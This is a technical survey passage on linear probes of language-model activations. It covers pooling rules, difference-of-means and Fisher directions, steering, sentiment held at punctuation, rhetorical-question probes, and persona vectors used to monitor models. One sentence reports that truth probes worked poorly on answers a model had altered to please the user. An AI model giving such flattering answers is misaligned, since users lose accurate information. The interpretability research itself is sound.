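Training a model improves its representation of topic as well as genre, so a probe can score higher on a trained model than on a random one by detecting topic alone. Suppose the sports reports in the probe's training set are about football and those in its test set are about rugby. In a trained model, "football" and "rugby" have similar vectors, so a probe that relies on "football" can also classify the rugby reports. In a random model the two vectors are unrelated, and the football cue doesn't help.

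Averaged activations in trained models are also sensitive to the exact words used. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares each text with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares most of its words but has a different meaning. At every depth in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, the distractor was sometimes closer to the text than the paraphrase was, though less often in the later layers.

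Web genres contain many words that a probe could use to tell them apart. Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, trained classifiers on CORE and traced their decisions to individual words. The strongest words for narrative texts included "newswire", "reuters", "bundesliga" and "nba". For how-to texts they included "recipe", and for discussions "forum". Some of these words name the text's source or subject and have little to do with how it is written. "Sports report", one of the eight categories in the genre study, is partly defined by its topic.

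Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, measured how much genre classifiers rely on topic cues. They trained classifiers on texts that had little to do with a given topic, then tested them on texts about that topic. With 1,000 training texts per genre, the F1 of RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, averaged 78.8% across 25 topics, compared with 94.9% when the training texts were on the test topic. With 30 texts per genre, the scores were 52.1% and 77.0%. Training updated the whole model, so the loss for a probe on fixed activations could be larger or smaller. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, found that GPT-4's performance also dropped significantly when the examples in its prompt came from a different subject area.

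Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues could have run the same test by holding out whole topics. As another check that takes little compute, they could have run a bag-of-words baseline, which classifies texts by word counts alone.

Chunk length may also contribute to the gap. If the averages include the start token, its unusually large vector gives the probe a cue to the chunk's length. Models develop such vectors during training, so the cue is much weaker in the random copy.

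### Story labels in SimpleStories

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, probed for properties of whole stories. They had GPT-4o-mini write about two million short English stories from prompts that specified a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature, such as a twist ending. These served as the labels, so no model had to label the stories afterwards. But a story doesn't always follow its prompt clearly. When GPT-4o-mini had to recover the labels from the text, it picked the right topic from a list of 48 in 49% of cases, and the right style from a list of 23 in only 14.5%.

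Finke and colleagues trained small language models on the stories and probed them with three kinds of pooling. Plain averaging did poorly, probably, they suggest, because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. Softmax weighting, the kind used in attention probes, often put nearly all the weight on one token. The best method by far multiplied each activation by its own score on a learned vector *q* before averaging. If *v* is the direction that then scores the result for one label, the passage score is

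((*q* · *h*₁)(*v* · *h*₁) + … + (*q* · *h*ₙ)(*v* · *h*ₙ)) / *n*

Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. A token with a score near zero on *q* contributes almost nothing, while several tokens with large scores can all contribute substantially. The overall score is an average of products, so it is no longer linear in the activations.

The paper gives no figures for this comparison. Its ranking seems to conflict with the success of averaging in the genre study, but the tasks differ. Nearly every line of a code chunk looks like code, while a twist ending may take up only two sentences of a 225-word story, so averaging dilutes it.

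Finke and colleagues also probed two altered versions of their 35-million-parameter model. The probes kept 50 to 80% of their relative accuracy with attention removed, and reached about 40% with all weights re-initialised.

Without attention, a token's activation can't depend on the tokens around it. The pooled vector is therefore the same whatever order a story's words are in, so at least half of the relative accuracy is available from an unordered list of words. The true share may be higher, because the remaining layers were trained with attention and removing it disrupts them. The fully re-initialised model also lacks trained word vectors, so it can't represent "pirate" and "ship" as related. Its 40% comes from word identity, any word-order information the random layers preserve, and chance.

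Finke and colleagues conclude only that the trained model has learned representations useful for the labels, and these results support that. The genre study compares a fully trained model with a fully random one, so it can't separate the benefit of better word vectors from the benefit of combining words in context. Testing Mistral-7B with attention removed would be a useful addition.

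## Sentiment across a review and truth in a short answer

Removing attention from a model shows how much a probe depends on attention, but not where attention moves the information. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues traced some of this movement for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small, older models. They found that information about sentiment collects at tokens that express no sentiment themselves, such as commas and full stops.

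### A sentiment direction from single adjectives

Tigges and colleagues filled a template about a film with an adjective and a verb, either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative. The prompt ended with "This movie is", so the model's next word showed which sentiment it had detected. They used five methods to find a sentiment direction in the activations at the adjective. The first two were difference of means and logistic regression. The next two used no labels. One took the line joining the centres of two clusters, and the other took the line of greatest variation. The fifth, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference-of-means and logistic regression directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the least similar pair of the five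 had 0.73.

These directions come from single words, so the researchers tested whether the model uses them in whole sentences. They ran the model on a text and on a partner text with the opposite sentiment, then replaced only the activation's component along the direction with its value from the partner. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, this swap along the difference of means reversed the model's answer for 82% of the template prompts but only 17% of pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of phrases from film reviews. The direction from distributed alignment search reversed the answer for 100% of the template prompts and 53.5% of the treebank pairs, while a random direction reversed almost none. Some of that method's advantage comes from training on the same effect that the test measures, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit.

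A word's score also changes from layer to layer. In "You never fail", the word "fail" scores as negative in the first layers of GPT-2 small and as positive a few layers later. The difference-of-means score at the negated word changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 89% of 27 such negations. A probe on an early layer would therefore give many negated words the wrong sign, whatever the pooling rule.

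### Commas and full stops as summary tokens

Each layer's attention has several heads, each of which copies its own selection of information between positions. In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found two heads that copied sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second occurrence of "movie", which served as a summary token, and a later head that read the sentiment from there.

They then tested a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and each story ends with "John feels very". They measured the gap between the logits for "excited" and "nervous", where logits are the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. Several important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about John, and less to the words in it.

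The researchers compared the commas with the words by swapping in activations from stories with the preferences reversed. They froze the attention pattern so that the swap couldn't change which tokens the model attended to. Swapping whole phrases, including their commas, reduced the logit gap by 75%. Swapping only the words reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the two commas reduced it by 37%.

A second experiment put irrelevant text, such as a remark about John's red hat, between the preferences and the end of the story. The preferences now ended in full stops. Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of swapping the full stops and divided it by the effect of swapping the phrases before them:

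| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of full stops relative to phrases |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The full stops mattered less than a third as much as the words when there was no text in between, and 15% more than the words when there were 22 tokens in between. The ratio could have risen because the full stops gained influence or because the words lost it, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. The table also covers only four distances in one kind of story, and Tigges and colleagues call the results a first step.

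Results on natural reviews were similar. Tigges and colleagues took one-sentence film reviews that contained a comma, added "Review Sentiment:" and kept those that the larger Pythia model classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. They conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas (18 of 38 points). The logit gap shrank by 71% in the first case and 18% in the second, which puts the share at only about a quarter, though that is still a lot for so few tokens. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, one point more than removing the sentiment direction alone, so commas seem to contribute little else to this task.

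### What a late token can be expected to hold

These results explain how a probe can find sentiment at a token far from any emotional word. Full stops already hold the sentiment of their sentences, so the model can move that information to the last token without needing to use every adjective in the review.

But a full stop may hold only the sentiment of its own sentence. In the party stories, the model has to keep John's preference separate from the other guest's, so each full stop is useful because it doesn't combine the two. If a scathing review closes with "The dessert was nice.", a probe at the final full stop could read mild approval. The prompts also ended with words that required a judgement, such as "Review Sentiment:", which made the overall sentiment useful at the end. Ordinary reviews don't end this way, and 22 tokens is short compared with a review of several hundred. Researchers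 therefore need to measure whether the last token of an ordinary review holds its overall sentiment.

### Last token, mean and maximum on the same texts

Sadeghi and Becker made that measurement for sentiment and truth in three instruction-tuned models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used one layer in each model, a little before the middle.

The truth data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with 5,882 reference answers labelled true or false. Each text was a question followed by one answer. The sentiment data consisted of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews, each cut to its first 120 words. The directions were computed from half of each dataset and evaluated on the remaining two quarters. All answers to a question stayed in the same part, which rules out the kind of overlap that may have inflated the genre scores for Mistral-7B.

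They compared three readings:

- **Last token:** compute the direction from last-token activations and score the last token.
- **Maximum:** keep that direction, score every token and take the highest score. AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, scores texts with the maximum too.
- **Mean:** average the activations over the text, compute a new direction from the averages and score the average.

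Sadeghi and Becker took the maximum and the mean over only the answer in the truth data and over the whole shortened review in the sentiment data, excluding special tokens. Each reading could use difference of means or any of 13 versions of it that account for scatter within the classes. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best version for each reading on the first evaluation quarter and compared the readings on the second. If they had used the same texts for both steps, a reading could have scored best just because one of its versions happened to suit those texts.

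There were 18 comparisons in all, so at the usual 5% level about one would look significant by chance even if the readings were equally good. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/18, the next smallest with 0.05/17 and so on. From the first p-value that exceeds its threshold onward, all comparisons count as not significant.

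The table gives the AUROC of the last-token reading and each alternative's difference from it. An asterisk marks differences that remained significant after the correction.

| Concept | Model | Last token | Maximum | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | LLaMA | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truth | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
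| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

Using the last token worked well for both concepts, and using the maximum was worse in all six cases. For truth in Gemma, the share of true–false pairs that the probe ranked incorrectly rose from 3.1% to 13.2%.

The mean did slightly worse than the last token on truth and slightly better on sentiment. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging doesn't hurt sentiment probes because sentiment is spread over the review. Truth in a short answer often depends on a word near the end. For example, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" have identical activations before the city's name under causal attention, so including those activations in the average dilutes the difference between the two answers. Answers are short, which may be why this dilution hurts the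 probe only slightly.

None of the gains on sentiment were significant after the correction, but a larger test set could well show a small real advantage for the mean. In Qwen, the rise from 0.968 to 0.983 cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.2% to 1.7%, and the uncorrected 95% interval for the gain, +0.003 to +0.029, excludes zero. The other two models moved in the same direction, but all three were tested on the same 500 reviews, so their results are not independent.

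### Why the maximum lost

The comparison is less fair to the maximum than to the mean, because the mean used a direction fitted to averaged activations, while the maximum applied a last-token direction to tokens throughout the text. Sadeghi and Becker therefore conclude only that a direction fitted at the last token doesn't carry over to scoring every token. They didn't fit a direction on all token positions, so the result provides little evidence about probes trained on individual tokens. They also tried the maximum with the direction from averaged activations, and that never beat the last token either.

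Part of the loss may come from taking the maximum. The two answers about Australia may share their highest-scoring token, in which case they get the same score although only one is true. The maximum also captures the strongest sign of truth, but the strongest sign of falsehood identifies a false answer. The lowest token score might therefore work better, though Sadeghi and Becker report no test of it. One compliment in a hostile review can also produce a high maximum, and a better direction would only make the compliment easier to detect.

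### Where the review stops

Yelp reviews were cut at 120 words, so the last token of a longer review can fall in the middle of a sentence, and the reviewer may not yet have reached the main complaint. The last-token reading still scored at least 0.968. Sentiment must therefore be available at many ordinary tokens, perhaps because attention carries it there from earlier full stops. The cut also means the table compares the mean with a somewhat arbitrary last token. The last token of a complete review might do better, or it might do worse if the review ends with a side remark, such as one about parking.

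Another of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments hints at how much the final words matter. They cut each review to its first 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was" and read the activation at the end of that phrase. The best AUROC was 0.964 in LLaMA, 0.941 in Qwen and 0.964 in Gemma, only 0.014 to 0.025 below the scores for 120 words without the phrase. The phrase may have helped by making sentiment useful for predicting the next word, as "Review Sentiment:" did in the earlier study. But the experiment changed both the length and the ending, and its effects can't be separated without also testing the 120-word texts with the phrase added.

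### From the best detector to the difference of means

The 13 adjusted versions come from one formula:

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is Fisher's formula with a constant λ added to the diagonal of Σ (*I* is the identity matrix). Each direction has length 1. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. Activations are much larger in some models than in others, so Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry.

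In the earlier toy case, where the variances are 1 and 9, τ is 5. Setting λ = τ weights the quiet and noisy entries in the ratio 7 to 3 and gives an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for difference of means and 0.93 for Fisher.

At the last token, AUROC was highest with λ near τ, at 0.96 to 0.98 for both concepts in all three models. With the plain difference of means, it was only 0.60 to 0.89. Gemma had the lowest scores, 0.60 for truth and 0.63 for sentiment, because most of the length of its difference vector lies along directions that don't carry the concept. Using the plain difference often lowered AUROC more than pooling did. Comparing pooling rules with difference of means alone could therefore give a different ranking, since the noise that the adjustment would have removed may affect some rules more than others.

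Sadeghi and Becker then used the same directions for steering. For truth, they measured how much steering widened the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, they cut the reviews to 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was" and measured the shift from words like "terrible" to words like "great". Because stronger steering would make any direction look more effective, they compared directions at a fixed side effect, defined as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences.

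The best values of λ for detection and steering were far apart. Each range covers directions within one standard error of the best:

| Concept | Model | Best for detection | Best for steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ |
| Truth | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Truth | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ |

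Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, for a total of 60 combinations of depth, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference of means than the best detectors did, though the ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truth in an early layer of LLaMA, where the difference of means didn't steer at all. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the chosen layer, but the 59 combinations can't be counted as separate cases because neighbouring layers of one model are far from independent.

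It is less certain how much worse the best detector steers. For truth, the direction at λ = τ had 21 to 64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference of means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% better. Much of the intermediate direction's gain came from computing the directions on long reviews and steering on short ones. When the same short texts were used for both, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen.

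### Why a good detector can push the wrong way

A probe can improve by using an activation entry unrelated to the concept. Suppose the concept raises the first entry of an activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Both entries have a variance of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both respond to the topic. The difference of means is (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.76. Fisher's direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). It subtracts most of the second entry, which cancels most of the noise and raises the AUROC to 0.95. But a push along Fisher's direction also lowers the second entry, which changes something else in the model and uses up part of the allowed side effect. It also moves the first entry only 74% as far as a push of the same length along the difference of means.

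Multiplying Fisher's direction by the covariance matrix of all the activations gives a multiple of the difference of means. Fisher's direction is a filter for detecting the concept despite noise, while the difference of means describes how activations with and without the concept differ.

The directions found by logistic regression and difference of means can nearly coincide. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives conditions under which they are strongly correlated and uses one to study the other. Tigges and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99 between them, which suggests that single adjectives in an early layer come close to this case. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, the cosine between the detection end of the family and the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026)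 notes that logistic regression can separate the classes better than difference of means where the class means are a poor guide.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this geometry explains the steering results. They assumed that only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means affects the model's behaviour. This assumption correctly predicted the region of the best steering directions in all six main combinations, but it predicted the sizes of the effects less well. In Gemma, the predicted effect for truth at λ = τ was 33% of the effect of the difference of means, while the measured effect was 64%.

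### What steering can confirm about a probe

Successful steering shows that a direction has a component that affects the model's output, but it is little evidence of how well the direction can be used to classify text. In Gemma, the plain difference of means detected truth with an AUROC of 0.60, which means it ranked about four in ten pairs of true and false answers the wrong way round. Steering along it still made true answers more likely relative to false ones.

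A probe can detect a concept well even in a layer where steering has little effect. In layer 28 of LLaMA, the best probe still detected truth with an AUROC of 0.94, but steering along the difference of means changed the log-likelihood gap by only 0.011, compared with 0.333 in layer 14. The information is still present in the late layer, but the model may already have used it. The limit on side effects differed between the layers, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, though this is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold drop.

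A steering test also needs a random direction for comparison. Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the concept direction raised the abstention rate by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, respectively. So steering in almost any direction would have produced some of the increase in LLaMA and Qwen.

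Removing a direction at chosen positions is a more informative test of a passage-level probe than adding it during generation, because adding it influences the text that comes next, while the probe is applied to text that is already there. Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction at commas and accuracy fell by 18 points, which showed that the model uses what the direction captures at those tokens. Running the same test at the last token of the 120-word Yelp reviews, with a question about sentiment after each review, would show whether the model relies on the information the probe finds there.

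## Rhetorical questions: equal accuracy from different directions

AUROC depends on how often positive texts outrank negative ones, but not on which positive texts come first, so two probes can have the same AUROC and put quite different texts at the top. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, found this pattern in probes for rhetorical questions, which people ask to make a point rather than to get an answer. Wording alone often doesn't settle whether a question is rhetorical. Ikumariegbe, Blanco and Riloff (2025), in *Studying Rhetorically Ambiguous Questions*, give the example of "Why not?", which accepts an invitation to coffee but asks for a reason after "Don't take the usual route."

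### Tweets and Reddit paragraphs

Yao and colleagues used two existing datasets. The first, from Zhuang and Riloff's *Exploring the Role of Context to Distinguish Rhetorical and Information-Seeking Questions*, contains 4,997 tweets that reply to another tweet with a question. Yao and colleagues put the earlier tweet before the question, which gave texts of 38.9 tokens on average. The second, by Ikumariegbe and colleagues, contains 971 questions from Reddit comments. Its texts are the paragraphs around the questions and average 58.5 tokens.

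The datasets also differ in size, selection and labelling:

| | Twitter | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and test texts | 3,200 and 1,000 | 384 and 484 |
| Share rhetorical | 47% | 63% |
| Which questions | the only question in a tweet of at least five words | questions ending in "why", "what", "why not", "so" or "how" |
| Annotators | three crowdworkers per question | two graduate students, but only one per training question |
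| Agreement (1 perfect, 0 chance) | 0.67 to 0.68 | 0.66 |

The main experiments used Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. For each dataset and model, Yao and colleagues reduced the activations to 64 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. They fitted three probes to these components: difference of means, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes by the widest margin.

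Keeping only 64 components changed the AUROC of difference of means by less than one percentage point. Yao and colleagues infer that the discarded components would add little to the trained probes either, because each explains well under 1% of the variance. This inference is less certain because Fisher's formula gives extra weight to entries that vary little, so a trained probe could lose useful information that difference of means barely uses.

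### Averaging compared with the last token

With difference of means, AUROCs in the early layers were similar, about 0.60 to 0.65, whether the probe used the average of all tokens or only the last one. In deeper layers, the last token reached about 0.8 and generally did better than averaging. With the last token, the trained probes reached 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit, and averaging did not improve on this.

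Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging makes information from the whole text available immediately, while the last token needs several layers of attention to gather it. After that, the average still includes many tokens that carry little information about rhetoric, which dilutes the signal. This explanation fits the curves, but they didn't test it directly.

On Reddit, the AUROC of the averaged activations also fluctuated from layer to layer. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the longer context. The Reddit training set is only about an eighth the size of the Twitter one, which makes any direction noisier. But the last-token probes used the same 384 texts and were steadier, so the small sample can't be the whole explanation.

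They also tried difference of means with averages over only the last 5 tokens, the last 10, or the question's own tokens. On Twitter, these averages were often as good as the last token in the middle layers, and sometimes slightly better. On Reddit, they were generally less stable and often worse, especially in Qwen.

Causal attention may explain part of this contrast. In the Twitter texts, the question comes after its context, so its tokens can draw on the earlier tweet. A Reddit question often sits in the middle of a paragraph. For example, one writer in Ikumariegbe and colleagues' data describes a plan to study public health, asks "Why?" and immediately answers "Because". The answer makes the question rhetorical, but the activations at "Why?" can't contain any information about it, while those at the last token of the paragraph can.

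### How far two probes agree

Yao and colleagues compared probes in three ways. Cosine similarity compares two directions *u* and *v* without reference to any texts:

cosine = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where |*u*| is the length of *u*. Spearman's rank correlation compares the orders in which two probes rank the same *n* texts. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of text *i*, and there are no ties, then

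rank correlation = 1 − 6(*d*₁² + … + *d*ₙ²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation between two probes is 1 if they put the texts in the same order, about 0 if their orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The Jaccard index, which measures how much two sets overlap, is the number of texts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Yao and colleagues calculated it for the 20% of texts that each probe ranked highest, and separately for the lowest 20%. Two unrelated rankings would give about 0.11. A value of 0.25 means that 40% of the texts in one probe's top fifth are also in the other's.

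An invented ranking of eight texts shows how these measures can differ from AUROC. Four texts are rhetorical (two long arguments and two jokes), and the other four are requests for information.

| Rank | Probe A | Probe B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Argument 1 | Joke 1 |
| 2 | Argument 2 | Joke 2 |
| 3 | Request 1 | Request 1 |
| 4 | Joke 1 | Argument 1 |
| 5 | Joke 2 | Argument 2 |
| 6 | Request 2 | Request 2 |
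| 7 | Request 3 | Request 3 |
| 8 | Request 4 | Request 4 |

Each probe ranks 14 of the 16 rhetorical–informational pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. The rank correlation between the two probes' rankings is 0.57. Their top two texts don't overlap (Jaccard index 0), but their bottom two are the same (Jaccard index 1). Someone collecting examples of rhetorical questions would find arguments with probe A and jokes with probe B.

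The real probes showed a milder version of this. Logistic regression and the support vector machine found nearly the same direction, with a cosine close to 1, but difference of means agreed with them only in part. Agreement was weaker still between a probe fitted on one dataset and a probe of the same type fitted on the other:

| Comparison | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-fifth Jaccard | Bottom-fifth Jaccard |
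| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means and trained probes, Twitter | mostly below 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | about 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Difference of means and trained probes, Reddit | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.25 | about 0.5 |
| Probes from different datasets | 0.2 to 0.4 | moderate, often 0.5 or less in deep layers for trained probes | often below 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The probes still had AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the dataset they weren't fitted on. They would seem to have found much the same thing if judged by AUROC alone.

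If two probes with an AUROC of 0.8 had nothing in common except the label, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.26, assuming normally distributed scores and equal classes. A rank correlation of 0.5 therefore means that the probes share something beyond the label. With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 also gives an expected Jaccard index of only 0.28 for the top fifths, so the low overlap is partly the same finding as the correlation.

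Yao and colleagues take the larger overlap at the bottom as a sign that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. On Reddit, the class sizes alone could produce this gap. About 66% of the test questions are rhetorical, so if two probes separated the classes perfectly, the top fifth would contain less than a third of the rhetorical questions, while the bottom fifth would contain more than half of the informational ones. If the probes also ordered the texts randomly within each class, their Jaccard index would be 0.18 at the top and 0.42 at the bottom. On Twitter the classes are nearly equal, and the same calculation gives 0.27 at the top and 0.23 at the bottom. Yao and colleagues still found the larger overlap at the bottom, so the Twitter result is better evidence for their interpretation.

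### Extended arguments and passing jokes

Yao and colleagues scored the Reddit texts with the difference-of-means directions from both datasets, at layer 48 of Qwen3-32B, to see what the directions had captured. The Reddit direction gave high scores to passages in which rhetorical questions organise an argument. Its highest-scoring text criticises human self-importance and uses questions such as "But what does it accomplish?" to move from one point to the next.

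The top-ranked text on the Twitter direction was a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking to make other people more interesting. It ranked 230th on the Reddit direction. The second-ranked text on the Twitter direction was a set of real requests for clarification about a legal bid for visitation rights, which the annotators had labelled informational. Yao and colleagues conclude that the Reddit direction responds to a stance developed over a whole passage and the Twitter direction to local question syntax.

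They discuss only three texts per direction and leave out some top-ranked ones because of sensitive content. They also compared text lengths as a numerical check. The top 1% of texts averaged 188.8 tokens on the Reddit direction and 126.4 on the Twitter direction, and the top 3% averaged 150.9 and 116.4. The Reddit direction's top texts are longer, as expected, but 1% of this dataset is at most ten texts. All four averages are about twice the dataset average of 58.5 tokens or more, which is odd if the Twitter direction mainly detects short, local expressions.

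Length also correlates with the labels. Ikumariegbe and colleagues found that comments with a rhetorical "why" averaged 283 tokens, compared with 126 for an informational "why". The informational "why" ended the comment 57% of the time, compared with 9% for the rhetorical "why". These figures describe whole comments, but if paragraphs follow the same pattern, a last-token probe can do fairly well by detecting whether the text ends with a question mark. Length and position could then explain some of the preference for extended arguments. Comparing texts of equal length that all continue after the question would remove both cues.

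### Several directions or several datasets

Yao and colleagues conclude that models encode rhetorical questions along several directions that emphasise different cues. Their rankings clearly show that the probes select different texts. It is harder to establish that the model itself has several representations of rhetoric, because two probes can differ for other reasons.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even when they use the same texts and labels. Scatter within the classes can make the direction of a good detector very different from the difference of means, as Sadeghi and Becker showed for truth and sentiment, and the probes can then rank texts differently too. In the earlier example of two activation entries with correlated noise, only one entry carries the concept, yet the scores from difference of means and Fisher's direction have a correlation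 of just 0.44 within each class. Disagreement between probes fitted to one dataset is therefore weak evidence for several kinds of rhetoric.

This doesn't explain the low cosine between difference-of-means directions from different datasets, but small samples might. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the expected cosine between two difference-of-means directions computed from separate halves of the same data:

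expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*d*

Here *n* is the number of texts per class before the split, *d* is the number of activation entries, and ρ is the distance between the class means divided by the typical within-class standard deviation of one entry. For 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in a small Qwen model, the expected cosine was 0.98 to 0.99. Those classes are far apart, with ρ/√*d* between 0.84 and 1.56. Rhetorical and informational questions from the same site may be much closer together.

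The same reasoning applies to datasets of different sizes. If ρ/√*d* were 0.1 on both Twitter and Reddit, directions computed from 3,200 and 384 texts would have an expected cosine of about 0.66 even if the true direction were identical. If ρ/√*d* were 0.05, the expected cosine would be about 0.36, within the range that Yao and colleagues observed. They don't report this separation. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten toxicity probes trained on different subsets of one training distribution had an average cosine of 0.25.

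Sampling noise probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the directions, though. If it did, the direction from the much larger Twitter set should classify Reddit texts at least as well as Reddit's own direction does, but Yao and colleagues found a modest drop when they moved probes between datasets. Directions from different datasets can also have higher cosines. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) used two datasets to compute difference-of-means directions for whether a prompt contains enough information to answer. The cosine between them was 0.58 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.75 in a 7-billion-parameter one.

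The simplest check is to split each training set in half, compute a direction from each half, and use the cosine between the two directions as a reference. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) does this for directions computed from patient data. If the directions from two halves of the Reddit data also had a cosine of about 0.3, the low cosine between the Reddit and Twitter directions would be very weak evidence that the two datasets give different directions.

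The principal components are another possible cause. Each dataset has its own 64, and a direction fitted with them lies entirely in the space they span. If only half of the squared length of the Twitter direction lies in the Reddit space, the cosine between the two directions can't exceed 0.71. Yao and colleagues mapped the directions back to the full space before comparing them, but this doesn't restore what the reduction removed. Repeating the comparison on unreduced activations would show how much the reduction matters.

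Cosine is also a poor guide to how a probe will behave on new data, because it counts directions along which the activations hardly vary. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, weight the comparison by Σ, here the covariance matrix of all the target texts:

weighted cosine = (*u*ᵀΣ*v*) / √((*u*ᵀΣ*u*)(*v*ᵀΣ*v*))

Across several models, layers and types of task, a linear fit using the weighted cosine between logistic-regression probes from different datasets accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC on the new dataset. The ordinary cosine accounted for between 6% and 72%. With difference-of-means probes, the weighted cosine's share fell from 98% to 79% on the same data.

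This weighted cosine equals the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target texts. Yao and colleagues report rank correlations, which are closely related to it and aren't affected by directions along which the texts barely differ. The rank correlations are therefore better evidence that the probes disagree than the cosines of 0.2 to 0.4.

Even if the probes' directions really differ, the reason may be that the datasets define rhetorical questions differently. Zhuang and Riloff include any question whose main purpose isn't to get the information it literally asks for, which covers suggestions, criticism and jokes. They found that 71% of the questions about sensitive subjects were rhetorical, but only 20% of those about computers and electronics, so a probe trained on their Twitter data can gain accuracy by detecting topic. The Reddit questions all have one of five endings,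 and many introduce the writer's own answer. Probes trained on such different samples could find different directions even if the model also had a single direction for rhetorical intent. A fairer test would apply the same labelling rules to both sites and match the texts on topic, length and question form.

Fitting one probe to both datasets would show whether a single direction works for both. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, did this for truth in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on answers that the model had changed to please the user. A probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each one, so a general direction existed despite the poor transfer. After the researchers removed several general directions from the activations, new probes could still classify statements within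 the domain they were trained on, but did little better than chance on other domains. The model therefore had both general and domain-specific directions for truth, and the same could be true of rhetorical questions.

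## Traits and emotions: directions averaged over whole responses and stories

Yao and colleagues had to use rhetorical questions that people had already posted, so their two datasets differed in topic, length and labelling rules. Researchers who study character traits or emotions can instead have a language model write the texts, using the same questions or story topics for every class. They usually average the activations over most or all of each text. The average can still reflect more than the trait or emotion, because topic, wording and the instruction that produced the text also affect the activations on those tokens.

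### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as altruism. The usual method for finding one comes from Chen and colleagues (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method requires only a plain-language description of the trait, and researchers use the resulting difference of means both to steer models and to monitor them.

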